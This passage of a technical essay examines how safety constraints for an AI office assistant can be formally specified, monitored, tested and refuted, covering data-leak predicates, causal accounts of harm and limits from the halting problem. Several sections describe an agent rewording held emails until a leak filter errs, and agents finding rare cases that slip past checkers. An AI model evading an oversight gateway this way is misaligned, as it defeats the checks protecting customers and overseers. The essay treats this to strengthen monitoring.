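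A learned classifier, or a language model instructed to act as a judge, can recognise customer data in wording that no list of fields anticipates. Dalrymple and colleagues include logical formulas whose predicates are neural networks as one level on their scale of specifications. The people who labelled the training examples or wrote the judge's instructions decided some borderline cases, and the model extrapolates to the rest in ways that nobody chose. Its error usually has no bound like the 10 centimetres. Instead, an error rate is measured on a sample of test messages, and that rate applies to next month's messages only if they resemble the sample.

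The predicate can also be a query to a world model. A message then contains customer data if, according to the model, the recipient could learn something from it about a customer they can identify. This definition comes closest to what the company cares about. It covers "the baker in Mill Lane whose card failed twice", which includes no name or account number. The modeller now decides the borderline cases by choosing what recipients know and how likely an inference must be before it counts. Any mistake in the model becomes a mistake in the predicate. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that current world models learn statistical regularities well but often leave out causal dependencies and operating assumptions. Such a model might learn that emails to accountants rarely lead to complaints without representing what an accountant can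 infer.

Some invented figures show how these errors affect a proof. Suppose the agent carries out 10,000 tasks in a month, and in each one it tries to send one external email without asking for approval. A careful privacy officer would judge that 200 of the emails contain customer data. Suppose also that a verifier has proved, without any gap, that the gateway never releases a *flagged* external message without approval:

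$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall m\;\big(\mathit{send}(m)\wedge\mathit{ext}(m)\wedge\mathit{flag}(m)\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(m)\big)$$

All the error rates in this table are invented, and it assumes that the gateway identifies external recipients perfectly.

| Procedure behind the flag | Who decides borderline cases | Miss rate | Expected leaks (of 200) | False alarm rate | Needless holds (of 9,800) |
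|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the log | Designer of the log | 20% | 40 | 10% | 980 |
| Threshold on matching fields | Whoever sets the threshold | 5% | 10 | 2% | 196 |
| Learned classifier | Labellers, then the model | 0.4% | 0.8 | 1% | 98 |
| Query to a world model | Modeller | 2% | 4 | 6% | 588 |

The proof is equally good in every row, but any message with customer data and no flag goes out without contradicting it. The chance of a leak per task is

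$$\Pr(\mathit{cust}\wedge\neg\mathit{flag})=0.02\times\text{miss rate}.$$

This is 0.00008 for the classifier, just within C4's limit, and 0.004 for the label, 40 times the limit. The gateway's log would show no violation in either case because it records flags, so the company would have to read the emails to find the leaks.

The company could hold a message if either the label or the classifier flags it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that failure rates multiply when redundant safeguards fail independently, which here would mean missing only one message in 1,250. It is doubtful that these two fail independently, though. The label misses retyped text, and if the classifier also fails mostly on retyped text, combining them helps little.

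A predicate's position in the formula determines which of its errors are dangerous. $\mathit{cust}$ is in the "if" part of C1, so a miss causes a leak and a false alarm causes a delay. $\mathit{approve}$ is in the "then" part, so the dangerous error is a false "yes", such as when the queue records an out-of-office reply as consent. A cautious author therefore errs toward defining $\mathit{cust}$ broadly and $\mathit{approve}$ narrowly. Dalrymple and colleagues call such predicates "conservative", meaning that they aim to be sufficient but not necessary for safety.

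### A causal definition of harm

Harm is harder to define than customer data. Philosophers call definitions like the one behind C5 *counterfactual comparative* accounts, and have long known that these give odd results in some cases. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to repair the accounts using structural causal models in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

Their definition adds two things to the causal model. Each outcome gets a utility $U$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) for the person concerned, and there is a *default utility* $d$, roughly what that person could normally expect. An action $a$ with actual outcome $o$ harms the person if two conditions hold:

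- H1: The actual outcome is worse than the default, so $U(o)<d$.
- H2: There is an alternative action $a'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that doing $a$ rather than $a'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

*Strict* harm has a third condition, H3: the outcome that would really have followed from $a'$ is at least as good as $o$.

Suppose the agent sends a customer a payment reminder with the wrong date, so she pays slightly late and owes a £5 fee (utility 0.8). With no reminder she would have forgotten the invoice and owed £20 (utility 0.5), and with a correct one she would have owed nothing (utility 1). Let the default utility be 1, since customers can normally expect a company to get its dates right. The actual utility is below the default, so H1 holds. Sending the correct date would have led to a utility of 1, so H2 and H3 also hold, and the agent strictly harmed her. Under C5 the agent did not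 harm her, because 0.8 is more than the 0.5 she would have had with no reminder. If the agent's only options in the model are the faulty reminder and no reminder, the causal definition gives the same result as C5.

Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the dispute is about which options the model should include. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures him mildly. If the only options are hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition helps identify what the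 two sides disagree about, but not who is right.

The word "caused" in H2 matters too. Suppose the agent emails a customer's bank details to a fraudster, who empties the account on Monday. A second gang already had the details and would have emptied it on Tuesday. The customer loses the money with or without the email, so C5 holds. Let $E$ stand for the email, $S$ for the second gang having the details, $T$ and $K$ for the first and second thefts, and $L$ for the loss:

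$$T=E,\qquad K=S\wedge\neg T,\qquad L=T\vee K.$$

If the analyst sets $E$ to 0, $K$ becomes 1 and the loss remains. But Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation by Halpern that lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values. The second gang in fact took nothing, so the analyst can hold $K$ at 0, and then there is no loss without the email. The email therefore caused the loss, and it harmed the customer if the default is that she keeps her money.

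The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter is worse off without a tip than with one, but Beckers and colleagues think that a diner who leaves no tip harms him in the United States, where he can expect one, and not in European countries where he can't. The causal model and the utilities are the same in both places, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a strength. For the company, somebody therefore has to decide what each customer is entitled to expect before a verifier can start. For example, they have to decide whether the default for a customer who has received a loyalty discount every year for ten years includes that discount.

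### Objections and replies

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that this definition finds harm where there is none. In one example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot if the soldier's officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But the definition lets an analyst hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's choice counts as harm. Changing the default doesn't help, because any default that makes the shooting harmful also makes the officer's choice harmful.

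A defender can accept the verdict and reply that harm is not the same as blame, since a forest fire can harm people without being to blame. This seems reasonable as philosophy, but it is awkward in a specification, because C5 would then forbid some behaviour that made no difference to anyone.

Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default utility, as C5 does. In their main example, half of the patients with a disease survive untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills the 20 per cent who are allergic to it. The survival rate is 80 per cent with either treatment. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it, whereas the first treatment kills nobody. Their measure distinguishes the two treatments because it takes this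 difference into account.

Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can then never be harmful. This is a serious problem for C5, which holds automatically if the agent notices a fraudster draining a customer's account and does nothing, because the agent's behaviour and the baseline are identical. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison, and that an analyst can choose a different one. But whoever writes a specification has to choose the default action in advance.

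C5 and the definition by Beckers and colleagues can also miss damage that someone else repairs. If the agent wrongly charges a customer £50 and a colleague refunds it, the customer has as much money as before. Richens and colleagues can count the charge as harm by following only selected causal paths, but the constraint's author must then also choose those paths.

Other critics reject comparisons of individual outcomes altogether. If only the second treatment were available, a medical version of C5 would forbid it because it leaves some patients worse off, even though it raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, warn that when the outcome is death, policies chosen by the counterfactual approach will in general lead to more deaths than policies chosen by comparing group averages.

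The company could relax C5 to limit the share of customers whom the agent harms, which *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the harm rate. But if it compared each version of its agent only with the previous one, it could approve two updates in a row and end up with an agent that leaves most customers worse off than the original did. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example of this pattern with three options for tuberculosis patients. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. C5 as written avoids this problem, because if neither update leaves any customer worse off, no customer is worse off overall.

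Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, but they expect practical models to have few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because people tend to use machine learning where there are too many possibilities to list. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm either. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that one recent proposal fails when somebody performs several actions at once, as office agents routinely do.

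### Harmful advice and beliefs about harm

Suppose a customer asks the assistant whether she can postpone a loan payment by a month, and it tells her she can. Whether this harms her depends on the terms of her loan, whether another lender checks her record that month, and whether she follows the advice. The text of the advice is the same in every case. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues think a robust formal version of "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model. Under any of the causal definitions, the model would also have to predict what she would have done with different advice or none.

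A constraint against harmful advice could be reworded as "never give advice that the system believes to be harmful", which turns a question about the world into one about the system. A verifier would then need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because its answer is another output and may not match whatever produced the advice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) offers a partial alternative. It treats an AI as having an internal causal model and proves that observing the AI's behaviour narrows down how much harm it expects from a decision relative to a default. Outsiders could therefore estimate these beliefs, assuming that "well off" is a yes-or-no matter that experiments track.

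Even with a perfect reading of the system's beliefs, the substitute would not be equivalent to the original rule. A system can satisfy the substitute and still harm the customer if it wrongly believes its advice is harmless or has formed no belief about the matter. Training a system against the substitute might make the second case more common.

### What optimisation does to a proxy

Developers who can't define harm can use a proxy instead, such as complaints, refunds or a classifier's score. The filter that misses 0.4 per cent of messages with customer data is a proxy of this kind. That figure describes drafts written without regard to the filter. An agent that retries only half the time already doubles the chance of a leak. Suppose the agent instead rewords every message that the gateway holds, for up to 100 attempts in all, and that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting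 through. The chance that a message with customer data eventually gets out is

$$1-0.996^{100}\approx 0.33.$$

The chance of a leak per task rises from 0.00008 to about 0.0066, or 66 times C4's limit. This can happen without bad intentions, because the agent keeps trying drafts until the filter gets one wrong. Training can exploit the filter's errors more efficiently, because it makes the successful wording more likely next time, until the first draft gets through.

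So a low error rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how well a filter works against an agent that is optimising to get past it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude more generally that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially when the system is good at optimising or planning. Learning the specification from data doesn't remove the difficulty. They point out that even unlimited data from most sources doesn't determine a unique reward function, so two learned measures of customer welfare could give the same scores to every past case and different scores to the agent's next action. The company can at least make it harder for the agent to optimise against the filter. If the gateway ends a task after the first hold, the chance of a leak returns to 0.00008, and it should stay near there if the developers also keep the filter's verdicts out of training.

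### Stating safety for the whole system

Engineers can also reduce the trouble with predicates by using fewer of them. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but engineers can write a rule for the whole car, such as "while moving, the car never comes within one metre of any object", which refers only to speeds and distances. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this system-level approach when a component's task is hard to define.

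The rule for the car then sets a requirement for the detector. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. It covers 3 metres before braking and 15 while braking, so with the one-metre margin the detector has to report a stationary obstacle by the time the car is 19 metres from it. The detector can misclassify a pedestrian as a postbox without breaking the rule, as long as it reports an obstacle in time. Someone must still decide whether a drifting plastic bag counts as an object, and the detector will still miss some obstacles. But testers can now check the detector by measuring distances, without having to define "pedestrian".

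The office can do something similar for C1. The gateway can ignore what a message contains and hold every external email from a session in which the agent has opened a customer record:

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall m\;\big(\mathit{send}(m)\wedge\mathit{ext}(m)\wedge\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{read}\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(m)\big)$$

Here $\mathit{read}$ means that the agent opened any customer record, and the trace covers one session. Every predicate is now a field in a log, so the agent cannot get around the rule by rewording a message. The rule assumes that the agent keeps no memory between sessions. It also sends many more messages to the approver, who may start to accept them without reading them, which would make $\mathit{approve}$ the weak predicate.

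C5 has no such workaround. A car has to touch something to collide with it, and an emailed leak has to pass through the gateway, but a polite, approved email that reaches the right person can still harm a customer. Unless the company narrows C5 to harms it knows how to measure, such as fees and missed payments, it needs the world model.

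## Which constraints a finite observation can refute

Even if the company has settled its predicates and trusts its log, whether the log can prove or refute a constraint depends on the constraint's logical form. Karl Popper built much of his philosophy of science on this point as it applies to universal claims such as "all swans are white". One black swan refutes that claim, but no number of white swans proves it, since the next one may be black. One sighting proves "there is a black swan", and only a complete search could refute it. Finite observation may neither prove nor refute a claim that combines "every" with "some", such as "every substance has some solvent". A substance that has resisted a thousand liquids may still dissolve in the next one, and finding its solvent would not show that every other substance has one.

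C1 has the same form as the claim about white swans, while C3, which requires that every request eventually get an answer, has the same form as the claim about solvents.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave this distinction its standard mathematical form. They treat each run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that ends repeats its last state forever. A *property* $P$ is a set of runs, namely the runs that a rule allows. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a *safety property* if

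$$\forall\sigma\notin P\;\;\exists i\;\;\forall\beta:\;\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P.$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For C1, that beginning ends with the unapproved email. An approval five minutes later doesn't help, because C1 requires the approval to come first. $P$ is a *liveness property* if

$$\forall\alpha\;\;\exists\beta:\;\;\alpha\beta\in P,$$

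which means that every finite beginning $\alpha$ has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule. One of their examples is "guaranteed service", which is C3 without a deadline. Whatever requests are pending when a log closes, somebody could still answer them all the next day.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The agent only writes drafts until an approver signs off, and the sign-off does come" forbids other actions before the sign-off and also requires that the sign-off happen. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ contain every run whose finite beginnings can all continue into some run in $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ contain all runs except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The runs in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are then exactly those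 in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into a run in $L$. If the beginning has a continuation in $P$, that run is in $L$. If it has none, then no run with this beginning is in $\bar P$, so all of them are in $L$.

A finite record can refute a rule only by violating the rule's safety part. An email before the sign-off refutes the drafting rule, but the absence of a sign-off so far does not. The safety part of C3 allows every run, so no finite record can refute C3.

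A specification should be classified as a whole, though, because a finite observation can refute a set of constraints even when it can't refute any of them individually. Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states. Suppose one manager requires that the agent eventually stop sending email for good, and another requires that it always eventually send another email. No finite record refutes either rule alone, but no run satisfies both, so the combined requirement is already violated before the agent does anything.

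### Deadlines and monitors

A four-hour deadline turns C3 into a safety property. If the agent submits a request at 9:00 and the log reaches 13:01 without an answer, the rule is broken and a later answer can't repair it. A log whose last entry is at 12:50 can't refute the rule, because it doesn't show that four hours have passed. The new rule is also stricter than C3, since an answer after five hours breaks it.

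The choice between "less than" and "at most" can determine whether a finite observation can refute a limit. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) considers a system whose output must be strictly less than $\sqrt 2$. An output of exactly $\sqrt 2$ breaks this rule, but a tester who reads the decimals one at a time never finds out, because every finite string of those digits also fits a slightly smaller number. If the rule is "at most $\sqrt 2$", the tester can detect any violation, because an output above the limit exceeds it by some margin, which enough digits will reveal. For the same reason, "within at most four hours" is a slightly better rule than "in less than four hours" if the clock has any error at all.

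A monitor must have a chance of reaching a verdict at every point in a run, which requires more than a rule that some run could break. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a rule *monitorable* if every finite beginning has some finite continuation that settles whether the run satisfies it. This includes safety properties and *guarantee* properties, which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defines as those that a finite beginning can always confirm, such as "the agent files a report at some point". In its classic use, "monitorable" covers only safety properties, according to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019). A monitor for a safety property can report only "violated" or "inconclusive", as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out, so a green light for C1 on the company's dashboard can only mean "no violation so far".

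C3 without a deadline is not monitorable. Whatever the log contains, every request might still be answered, or a new request might never be answered, so a monitor would never reach a verdict. Knowledge of the system can change this, as *Towards Partial Monitoring* notes for rules in general. If the queue's software permanently deletes every request after 30 days, C3 is refuted when an unanswered request is deleted, because that request can no longer be answered.

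### Rules that tests can and cannot refute

Testing a language model is harder than checking whether all swans are white, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Torabi Dashti and Basin study testers who can observe what a system does but not how it does it. They call a rule a *prohibition* if removing behaviours from a system can never break it, and an *obligation* if adding behaviours can never break it. C1 is a prohibition. "The agent is able to produce a correct refund letter" is an obligation. No number of bad letters can refute it, because the next letter could be correct, which would verify it.

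A new proof establishes that tests can refute only prohibitions and verify only obligations, leaving aside trivial rules that every system or no system satisfies. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have too many inputs to try. The new proof doesn't depend on the number of inputs and holds even for infinitely many tests, because a system that has always responded in one way might still be capable of responding in another.

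*Hypersafety* is the counterpart of a safety property for rules that compare runs. Every system that breaks a hypersafety rule can produce a finite set of finite traces that no compliant system could produce. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that finite tests can refute exactly these rules. Their result includes earlier work by Clarkson and Schneider as a special case.

C2 ought to qualify, but the HyperLTL formula given for it earlier does not quite. That formula constrains two runs only if their other inputs are equal *forever*. Suppose two runs have had identical inputs so far and have sent different emails. If tomorrow's inputs differ, the formula is true of the pair after all, so the different emails refute nothing today. The company can repair the formula by requiring the outputs to agree for as long as the inputs have agreed:

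$$\forall\pi\;\forall\pi'\;\big((o_\pi=o_{\pi'})\;\mathsf{W}\;(i_\pi\neq i_{\pi'})\big)$$

$\mathsf{W}$ ("weak until") means that the left side holds at every event until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. One difference in outgoing mail after identical inputs is now enough to refute the constraint.

Refuting C2 takes two runs, but other rules need more. For example, refuting the claim that a curve is a circle can take four points, because three points usually fit some circle. Some privacy rules cannot be refuted by any test. One example, from the discussion of HyperLTL, is the rule that every run must have a partner run that has a different customer record but sends the same mail. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that no test can refute a simplified version of this rule for *any* system, because the missing partner may always be among the runs the tester hasn't seen.

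Some rules can be refuted but not enforced. Suppose the agent must never send out a script that would delete a file. If it sends one, a tester can confirm the breach by running the script until it deletes something. A gateway that has to decide before releasing the script may wait forever, because it can't always distinguish a script that will delete a file after a very long run from one that never will. The rule "never send out a script that runs forever" is harder still to check, because sending a single such script breaks it, but no procedure can recognise all of them. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove with similar examples that every rule about single runs that a monitor can enforce is refutable, but that some refutable rules can't be enforced.

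### What reading the code adds

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how far a gatekeeper can get in certifying programs as permanently safe by reading their code as well as watching them run. This single-author preprint is recent, so other researchers have had little time to check it. However, its main proofs are fairly short, and much of the material is classical, as Pérez-Acle says. It builds on Alan Turing's halting problem and Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. The main parts Pérez-Acle claims as new are the separate treatment of permitted and forbidden programs and the results about what evidence can confirm, what is lost under a time limit, and what a gatekeeper can still guarantee.

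In the preprint's setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and the gatekeeper may read each one and run it for as long as needed. The rules closely resemble C1, C2 and C3. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, must publish the same output whatever value a secret has, and must eventually answer every input. The forbidden operation is a fixed instruction, so the problems with predicates do not arise. A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every member and nothing else. The procedure may run forever on a program outside the set.

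Theorem 1 states that for "never perform the forbidden operation", the violators are confirmable and the compliant programs are not. For the other two rules, neither group is. The argument about the forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle takes from Alfonseca and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Take any computation $M$ and write a program that runs $M$ silently and performs the forbidden operation if $M$ ever stops. This program is safe exactly when $M$ never stops.
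2. Suppose some procedure could confirm every safe program. It could then confirm, for every computation that never stops, that it never stops.
3. Simply running a computation confirms that it stops, if it does. By alternating between the two procedures, a gatekeeper could therefore decide for every computation whether it stops.
4. Turing showed that this is impossible. If a decider $D$ existed, somebody could write a program that takes a program's code, uses $D$ to predict whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given *its own* code, this program makes $D$ wrong.

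Such programs can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have not settled the conjecture, but they know of no counterexample below $4\times10^{18}$. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and found no violation. A similar program, run as a control and based on the false claim that every square is below one million, produced a violation at step 1,001.

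Theorem 2 describes which sets of programs evidence can confirm, for rules that depend only on visible behaviour. A set is confirmable exactly when some program can generate a list of finite records such that the set's members are the programs whose behaviour extends a record on the list. A program in the set therefore stays in it whatever else it does, and a finite part of its behaviour is enough to show that it belongs. The set of programs that perform the forbidden operation meets both conditions. The set of safe programs does not, because a safe program's behaviour so far could also be the start of an unsafe program's. The set of programs that answer every input also fails, because no finite record covers every input.

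Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit function on a given input. This advice is sound but limited, because a confirmed call to the audit function doesn't establish that the program leaks nothing afterwards, and most of what the company fears involves things the program must never do.

### Two verdicts on C2

Torabi Dashti and Basin say that finite tests can refute C2, while Pérez-Acle says that no procedure can confirm every violation of it. Both are right, because they assume different observers.

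Suppose two runs differ only in a customer's record. One publishes 17 and then 42, and the other publishes 17 and then 43. The second values differ, and nothing either run does later can change that, so C2 is refuted for both kinds of observer. Now suppose the other run has published only 17 so far. It may publish 42 later, or it may never publish again. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the values and their order but has no clock, so it can't distinguish a slow run from one that has stopped publishing for good. If the run has stopped, the system breaks C2 and nobody can confirm it. HyperLTL instead compares the runs event by event, so the missing 42 already counts as a difference.

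The version without a clock fits a category that Torabi Dashti and Basin describe, in which rules combine a prohibition with an obligation. An example is "give exactly one output for each input". Tests can expose a system that gives two outputs for one input, but not a system that gives none. Likewise, tests for C2 expose agents that send different emails, but may miss agents that leak information by not sending an email. For example, if the assistant sends a renewal offer to every customer except those in arrears, the absence of an offer reveals the debt.

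The company therefore has to choose between a rule that treats harmless delays as breaches and one that misses some leaks. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which compared each program's outputs after a fixed number of steps, suggest that the choice matters less when runs end. In the longest tests, of 4,096 steps, the comparison wrongly rejected 5,434 compliant programs, each of which published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds. It made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs whose two runs both stopped within the limit. Most office tasks end, so the company could wait until both runs have finished and then compare everything they sent.

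### Time limits and random programs

Any real computer limits how long a program can run. Under a limit of $T$ steps, every one of these questions has a computable answer, because a gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker, even one that analyses the code, can be both always right and much faster than this. For any checker, there is a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a verdict that arrives well before the limit is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly $T$ steps on that program, up to a constant factor under the usual assumptions about how efficiently programs can simulate each other. In a simulation with eight checkers, only the one that ran the program for the whole limit was right about the program written against it.

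That is the worst case, and ordinary programs are much easier to test. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Across the whole collection, tests of 64 steps missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

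These figures show that the obstruction is rare among random programs, but they are weak evidence about an AI agent, whose programs are not random. Loops that wait a long time before acting are common in real software, and an agent under pressure to get past a checker may find the rare cases, as the rewording agent found the filter's errors.

### Programs built to be checked

People who want to verify software have a standard reply to the halting problem, which is that nobody has to verify *every* program. Engineers can write programs in a form that makes the proof easy and refuse to run anything else. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem is a precise form of this reply. Let $P$ be the programs that a rule permits, $O$ the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to let through, and $A$ the programs that it does let through. The gatekeeper needs

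$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can admit every program in $O$ and none outside $P$ exactly when some *decidable* set $A$ lies between them, where decidable means that a program can always determine in finite time whether something is in the set. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable $A$ is enough. When $O$ equals $P$, the result for gatekeepers that always decide reduces to an earlier one by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider. The preprint makes the theorem useful by adding a gap between what a gatekeeper must admit and what it may admit.

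For C1, the company could admit only programs that send email through one function, which holds each external message with customer data until an approver has accepted it. If the programming language is restricted enough, a simple check of a program's text can show whether it has any other way to reach the network. A version of the Goldbach program that sends its email through this function would pass. Nobody would need to settle the conjecture first, because if the program ever found a counterexample, its email would be held for approval. The Linux kernel already does roughly this with extension programs, admitting only those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some safe ones.

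Any such list leaves out some safe programs. For any sound list, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for evidence of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. The list can never certify this program, so the program never performs the operation and is therefore safe. The program has no practical use, but crude lists also exclude more useful ones. Pérez-Acle examined every possible system of a simple kind with three to five states. The crudest list, which admits only systems that don't contain the forbidden operation, included 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, the share included by the crudest list fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. A better list would include more safe systems, since systems this small can be classified exactly.

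So the impossibility results are a good reason to distrust a product that claims to recognise every safe program an agent might write, but not to give up on proving C1 for a gateway. The theorem alone doesn't determine whether a suitable $A$ exists for a given agent, because that depends on how much the company needs the agent to do.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), another preprint, uses similar mathematics to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. It studies an agent that asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. In its main construction, the agent runs a harmless program and, if it returns a result, then runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will be unsafe therefore means predicting whether the harmless program stops, which is the halting problem. The paper also reports that the question becomes decidable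 but intractable under finite limits, and that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

The paper's title claims more than its results show. The paper defines a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as some known dangerous program, and by Rice's theorem no filter can recognise all such programs. The company's gateway only has to stop an email, whatever program produced it, so it doesn't need to recognise dangerous programs. It can do this for a group of agents as well as for one if all their mail passes through it.

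According to Pérez-Acle, a 2026 preprint by Ray comes closer to this situation. Assuming that the predicates have reliable answers, Ray finds that the rules a gate can enforce before an agent's tool calls are safety rules for which the gate can recognise every acceptable beginning of a run. In two other 2026 preprints on different limits, Gumbau Mezquita extends results based on the halting problem to systems that improve themselves, and Santos-Grueiro argues that finite tests can fail to distinguish between several hypotheses about a system's norms.

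### What a mismatch refutes

All of this assumes that the log is right. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances, so when it fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. If the log shows an external email with customer data and no approval, the system may have broken C1, but the classifier may instead have mislabelled the message, or the queue may have lost the approval.

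In the earlier invented figures, the classifier flags about 199 of the 200 emails that contain customer data, but also 98 of the others. If all the flagged emails went out without approval, about a third of the apparent violations would be errors in the predicate, so a single flagged email would not be enough to refute the constraint. A privacy officer can check by reading the email. For the queue, the company can submit test requests with known answers and see whether they all appear in the log.

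Duhem's point also lets a vendor escape any refutation by blaming the classifier or the log. Popper's answer to such evasions was that scientists should decide in advance which observations would count against a theory, and should not rescue it afterwards with assumptions invented to save it. The company and its vendor could likewise agree in their contract, for example, that the privacy officer's reading decides what counts as customer data, and that an email with no matching entry in the approval log counts as unapproved.

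No message can show by itself that C5 was violated, because C5 compares what happened to a customer with what would have happened without the agent. If the world model implies that a customer would have been better off without the agent, the vendor can reject the model, and often nobody can prove the vendor wrong. However, a randomised experiment can sometimes refute C5 without the model's equations. If the agent leaves nobody worse off, every customer who would avoid financial difficulty without its emails also avoids it with them, so the emails cannot raise the share of customers in difficulty. If that share is 50 per cent without the emails and 60 per cent with them, the emails left at least 10 per cent of customers worse off, apart from sampling error. This inference assumes that one customer's emails don't affect another customer. It also works only when the emails push more customers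 into difficulty than they keep out of it, so the earlier experiment, with equal shares in both halves, could not settle C5.

For each constraint, the table lists what could refute the claim that the office assistant always satisfies it. No finite set of observations can prove any of these claims.

| Constraint | Kind of rule | What would refute the claim | What the refutation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
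| C1 | Safety property | One trace with an unapproved external email that contains customer data | The log is complete, and the predicates are right about this email |
| C2, event by event | Hypersafety | Two finite traces with the same other inputs and different outgoing mail | The inputs, including any random numbers, really were the same |
| C2, ignoring timing | Partly refutable | Two traces with different emails at the same position, but not one run that has merely sent less so far | As above |
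| C3 | Liveness property | No finite trace, unless something rules out a later answer | Knowledge of the queue, such as permanent deletion after 30 days |
| C3 with a four-hour deadline | Safety property | One trace that shows more than four hours without an answer | The clock is accurate enough |
| C4 | Bound on a probability | No single trace, but a high enough frequency of leaks over many tasks, with some chance of error | The sampled tasks represent the agent's work |
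| C5 | Counterfactual | No log by itself, but an experiment in which customers do worse with the agent, or a world model that implies harm | Random assignment without effects between customers, or a correct model |

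## Searching for a run that breaks a constraint

One unapproved email with customer data refutes the claim that the office assistant always satisfies C1. Engineers use "falsification" to mean searching for such a violation with a program that tries inputs on the system in a test environment or a simulation. The search works best when the program can estimate how close a run that obeys the rule came to breaking it.

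### Scoring a near miss

Suppose two delivery drones must always stay at least 5 metres apart. In three simulated flights, their closest distances are 9, 6 and 4.5 metres. The first two flights both satisfy the rule, but the second comes much closer to breaking it. Subtracting the 5-metre limit from each distance gives robustness values of 4, 1 and −0.5. The value is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size shows by how much.

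For longer formulas of signal temporal logic, a program computes the value from the inside out. Write $\rho_t(\varphi)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ at time $t$ of a run, and $f_t$ for a measured quantity at that time. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho_t(f>c) &= f_t-c, \qquad \rho_t(f<c) = c-f_t\\
\rho_t(\neg\varphi) &= -\rho_t(\varphi)\\
\rho_t(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2) &= \min\big(\rho_t(\varphi_1),\,\rho_t(\varphi_2)\big)\\
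\rho_t(\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho_{t'}(\varphi)\\
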